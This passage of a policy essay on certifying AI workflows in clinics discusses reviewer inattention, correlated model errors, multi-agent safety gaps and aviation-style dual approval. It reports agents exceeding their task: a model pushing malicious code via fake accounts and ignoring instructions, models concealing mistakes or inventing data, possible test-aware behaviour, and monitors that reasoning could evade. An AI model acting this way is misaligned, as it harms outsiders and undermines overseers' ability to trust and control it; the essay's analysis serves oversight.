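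An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, provides stronger evidence of misplaced trust. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Real systems may be wrong less often than the simulated one, which would give radiologists even less practice at catching errors.

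Alerts can lose their effect too. *From model failure to system harm* reports that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat, and that doctors performing colonoscopies respond less to computer prompts over a series of procedures. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, experts examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings. They considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but judged clinicians' responses to the warnings justified only 28% of the time.

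Adding an AI reviewer may not solve the problem, because the reviewer may check too little if its prompt understates the error rate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked AI-written drafts against companies' financial statements, one line at a time. When the true error rate was 30% but the prompt gave it as 3%, the model looked up about seven fewer lines per draft than when the prompt gave the true rate. The model caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A clinic using an AI checker could avoid this by having code require every check, whatever the expected error rate.

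A reviewer's inattention can completely hide a decline in accuracy. If 1% of renewals are wrong and the pharmacist catches 90% of the errors in her sample, she will record an error rate of 0.9%. If the true rate rises to 3% and she catches only 30% of the errors, she will still record 0.9%. The clinic can detect the change by planting errors in her sample. If she finds only 30% of them, and they are about as hard to spot as real ones, the clinic can divide 0.9% by 0.3 to estimate that 3% of its renewals are wrong.

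## Risks that workflow certificates miss

A clinic can learn a lot from attentive reviewers and good alarms about the requests that pass through its own workflow, but it learns nothing from them about what the same model does elsewhere, and little about problems that start between approved workflows. Certifying more workflows won't close all of these gaps, and some also call for approval of the model.

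### Misuse and agents that exceed their task

Criminals won't apply to have their workflows certified, so only checks on the model and defences elsewhere can deal with deliberate misuse. This limitation is no reason to stop certifying the clinic's workflow.

An agent can also do harm by going beyond the task an honest user gave it. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It found that in ten of the 122 runs, an agent had acted without permission against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an unrelated developer's software project and used fake accounts to press for the code to be accepted. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of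 the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out that the test ran with internet access on and without the safeguards that come with Fable 5.

In September, OpenAI released six cases of AI misbehavior that arose during training or testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. They included attempts to conceal mistakes, invent data and act without permission. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated two later cases as critical but took months to discover or disclose them. A clinic would probably not notice such incidents any sooner.

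*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other models would do the same. The researchers put eight of them through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. They counted how often a model then sent malicious code to an outsider, and read its reasoning to see why it held back in the other runs.

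| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
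| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

All eight models did the same kind of task, so a certificate that didn't name the model would miss most of the difference in risk. In these exercises, replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would cut the rate from 60% to 0.3%, while replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra would raise it from 0% to 32%.

The two zeros are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped at practical obstacles, so it might do worse in a workflow where an attack is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, but Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected a test. Astra's 32% may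 be too high. In 89% of runs it wrote that its tools were returning made-up results, and it might act differently with real targets.

Workflow limits are a good defence against this kind of failure if code enforces them. The clinic's model has no tools, so even a model with Mythos 5's habits could do little harm beyond filling in a form badly. Written instructions are much weaker. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulation and added evidence to Mythos 5's notes that the developer was a real outsider. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every run, even with 16 additions, so a certifier who only questioned the model would have been wrongly reassured. When the notes also told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

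### Failures shared by many workflows

Hundreds of certified workflows may depend on one model. When export controls took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks, every workflow built on it lost its model at the same time, no matter how well it had done in its own tests.

Mistakes can coincide too. Suppose 500 clinics use the same model, and an update makes it misread "I've come off the tablets", so the clinics renew drugs that their patients have stopped taking. Over ten years, the clinics may make no more errors in total than if each used a different model and the models failed at different times. But pharmacists and hospitals can cope with a week of errors from one clinic more easily than from 500 at once, and a patient who tries a second clinic may get the same wrong answer.

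Using different models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did pairs of accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures.

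Some of this agreement may have innocent causes. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will be marked wrong together. The models are also old by now, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites more recent work whose title puts a panel of nine AI judges at "two effective votes". By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so a correlation of about 0.44 would reduce nine judges to two.

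Shared errors matter a good deal when a clinic has one model check another. If each model independently misreads 2% of messages, both will misread about one message in 2,500 (0.04%). If the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both will misread one in 100 (1%).

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then imagined firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked interviewees at random, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some of the 20% were no doubt poor candidates whom careful recruiters would also have rejected. Still, each firm could test its own hiring workflow, find nothing wrong, and not learn that the other 19 had rejected the same people.

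An authority that holds every configuration record could at least see when many workflows depend on the same model. EU law has required banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers since January 2025, partly so that supervisors can see where too many banks depend on one company. A similar register of certified workflows would let an authority stagger model upgrades or require a fallback for the most critical tasks. Sharing a model has one advantage, because a fault that one clinic reports can lead to a fix for all 500.

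### Approved parts that work badly together

Suppose the clinic has a second certified workflow, which turns hospital letters into short notes. Its specification requires only diagnoses and appointments, because doctors used to check the full letters for drug changes. The renewal workflow reads the notes. If a hospital stops a patient's lisinopril, the note leaves this out and the software renews the drug, even though both workflows meet their specifications.

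*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied the related question of whether a team of agents acts as safely as a single agent that uses the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, with each programmer responsible for one part of the program. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

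Single agents chose safety more often than teams did. With Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A team that behaves well on one task may therefore behave badly on another.

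Much of the sepsis gap came from agents leaving safety to somebody else. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and team agents were also less likely to try to fix the problem when they noticed missed patients. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and attempted a fix, the difference fell to 4 points, which could be due to chance. These behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

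Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and give one agent authority over the safety of the whole program, including the right to change any part of it.

These agents all used Claude models and were building one program together, so the numbers don't apply to separately certified workflows, though the remedy probably does. The clinic could make one person responsible for what happens to patients across all its workflows, and could run tests on cases that pass through more than one. Ten workflows make 45 pairs, but only the pairs that exchange data or patients need a joint test. Each certificate should list the workflows that feed into the certified one, so that the clinic knows to retest renewals when the letter-reading software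 changes.

### Assistants without a single workflow

A receptionist at the clinic could skip the certified software, paste a patient's message into a general assistant and ask whether a prescription renewal looks safe. No certificate covers the answer, and nobody can define an intended use for a product that people use for so many unrelated purposes.

The company behind an assistant could take a random sample of its conversation records and sort it by subject to see what people ask. This would give a usable estimate of D, the population of cases in the formula R = E[u(x)]. For most subjects, though, the company would still lack u, which marks each answer right or wrong, because people agree far less on questions like whether to leave a husband than pharmacists do on whether to renew lisinopril.

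A more practical approach is to certify particular functions inside the assistant, just as a supermarket needs a pharmacy licence only for its pharmacy counter. The assistant could pass every renewal request to a certified workflow instead of deciding it itself. Testers could then write 300 renewal requests, some of them indirect, and count how many the assistant handles without passing them on.

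Certifying by intended use also gives companies a reason to say little about what their products are for. The FDA can consider advertising and other evidence of a company's intent as well as the label, which stops the most obvious evasions. This helps less when a company has no particular use in mind but millions of people ask its product about their medicines anyway. For those uses, the only available checks are approving the model and monitoring the service.

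### The cost of many approvals

Certifying each task separately could overwhelm regulators. If 5,000 clinics each designed ten workflows, a regulator would have 50,000 to examine. At 40 hours each, the examinations would take two million hours, a year's work for more than 1,100 people, not counting retests after upgrades. Overloaded examiners might start approving applications without reading them, as a tired clinician might do with renewals.

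The cost also falls unevenly. Suppose the testing and paperwork for a certificate cost $60,000. A software company that sells the workflow to 500 clinics pays $120 per clinic, while a rural clinic that builds its own pays the full amount. The FDA charges small businesses a quarter of its standard fee for a 510(k) review, but fees are usually a small part of an application's cost.

Regulators could avoid most of the burden by certifying products instead of each clinic's copy. If the same 5,000 clinics bought from 20 companies with ten workflows each, there would be 200 certificates and 8,000 hours of examination. Each clinic would still have to check its own records, staff and mix of patients, which might take half a day per workflow. Regulators could also leave low-risk tasks, such as booking appointments, to the firms that run them. But fewer products would mean more clinics relying on the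 same software, and probably on the same few models, so shared failures would be worse.

### Splitting a risky task

A company could avoid a strict review by splitting its product into tools that are certified separately. Suppose software that changes the doses of blood-pressure drugs would need a certificate that is hard to get. The company could instead offer one tool that averages a patient's readings, another that looks up the guideline for that average, and a third that fills in a prescription form from a number. Each tool looks harmless, and the company can state in each application that a later step will catch any mistake. Together the tools change doses, possibly without anyone checking the changes.

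Existing law leaves some room for this. The EU's AI Act exempts certain tools in high-risk fields if they perform only a "narrow procedural task" or prepare for an assessment that someone else makes. The exemption makes sense for a tool that sorts documents into folders. The Act denies it to any system that profiles individuals, which should catch most attempts to split up the ranking of job applicants.

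US banks have dealt with a similar trick for decades. They must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers make several smaller deposits instead. Banks therefore have to add up each customer's deposits over the day, and splitting deposits to avoid the report is a crime. A regulator of workflows could likewise start from the final action, such as a changed dose, trace every automated step that contributed to it, and require one certificate covering all of those steps. This works when one firm runs the whole chain or has to disclose its suppliers.

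Workflow certification doesn't work against someone who hides the workflow's purpose. Srinivasan and colleagues cite research by Jones and others in which attackers combined individually safe models to do harmful tasks that neither model could reliably do alone. For example, a capable model might do the difficult but harmless parts, and a weaker model that refuses fewer requests might do the rest. Neither supplier would see the whole task, so testing each model separately wouldn't reveal the danger either.

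### Two approvals for one aircraft

Several of these problems affect the model in every workflow that uses it, which suggests approving the model and the workflow separately. Aviation has long done something similar. A manufacturer gets a type certificate for an aircraft's design, which includes operating limits that pilots must respect. An airline needs its own certificate, which lists the aircraft it may fly and the kinds of operation it may carry out.

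US rules for long flights over water cover both the equipment and how the airline uses it. An airliner with two engines must normally stay within an hour's flight, on one engine, of a suitable airport. To go further, the regulator must have approved both that combination of aircraft and engine and the airline's maintenance, planning and crew training for longer routes. The airline must also keep counting engine failures. On routes up to two hours from an airport, it must look for a common cause if its engines shut down in flight more than 0.05 times per 1,000 engine hours.

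The arrangement fails if the operator doesn't know what the manufacturer assumed. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a fault in a new flight-control system within seconds. The manuals it gave to airlines didn't explain the system, so airlines couldn't test the assumption or train pilots for it.

### Car parts with written assumptions

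ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", meaning a part designed before anyone knows which car it will go into. The supplier states what it assumes about the car and shows that the part is safe if those assumptions hold. The carmaker then has to confirm each assumption.

Suppose a chip maker assumes that a separate circuit will restart its chip if the chip sends no signal for 50 milliseconds. Even if the chip passed the chip maker's tests, a carmaker that wants to use it in its brakes must include such a circuit, have the chip changed, or show that doing without the circuit is harmless.

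A language model could come with assumptions of this kind, such as "code will check the format of every reply" or "the model will have no unsupervised access to the internet". The comparison is weaker for error rates. A chip maker can state how often its chip will fail within a given temperature range, and the figure will hold in most cars. But how often a model misreads messages depends on who writes them, so the clinic would still have to measure that rate itself.

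### What a model developer would have to state

A language model's closest equivalent to a supplier's safety manual is its system card, a report the developer publishes with a new release. System cards mostly cover what the model can do and how it behaved in the developer's tests, but a workflow certifier would need somewhat different information.

| What the certifier needs | What developers published in 2026 |
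|---|---|
| The exact version, and notice before it changes or closes | Version names and retirement notices; small changes to a hosted model can still go unannounced |
| The conditions under which the safety results hold, such as safeguards, tools and length of task | Descriptions of tests, but rarely a list of conditions for the buyer to confirm |
| How often the model exceeds its instructions, by type of task | Test results and accounts of individual incidents |
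| How far to trust those tests | Some figures on how often the model suspects a test |
| New problems found after release | Disclosures at times and in forms that the developer chooses |

Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It lists both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model itself as routes to severe harm. It also warns that models like Astra could evade monitors that read their reasoning, at least when testers tell them to try. A certifier can act on this warning by refusing to accept such a monitor as a workflow's only safeguard.

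Overall ratings are less useful than results for a specific kind of task. The same OpenAI summary describes Astra as less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, yet in AISI's exercises Astra attacked outsiders in 32% of runs and Sol in 7%. Both can be true because the overall comparison covers many kinds of test. A firm that wants an agent for security work needs the results for security tasks.

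Incident reports would help most if they were comparable. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 24 from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. It notes that many of the public accounts give very little information, which makes the incidents harder to grade and interpret. The difference in counts may mostly reflect which company documented more. A buyer who only counted incidents would penalise the more candid developer. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI conceded that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour.

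According to Fortune (2026), after a serious incident involving a model with systemic risk, EU rules give the developer 15 days to send the AI Office a report, or two days in the worst cases. But the clinic may never hear of those reports. When an aviation regulator finds a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, it issues a directive requiring every operator of that type to inspect or repair its aircraft by a set date. An authority with a register of configuration records could do the same for models by looking up which workflows use the faulty version and telling their owners what to test or switch off.
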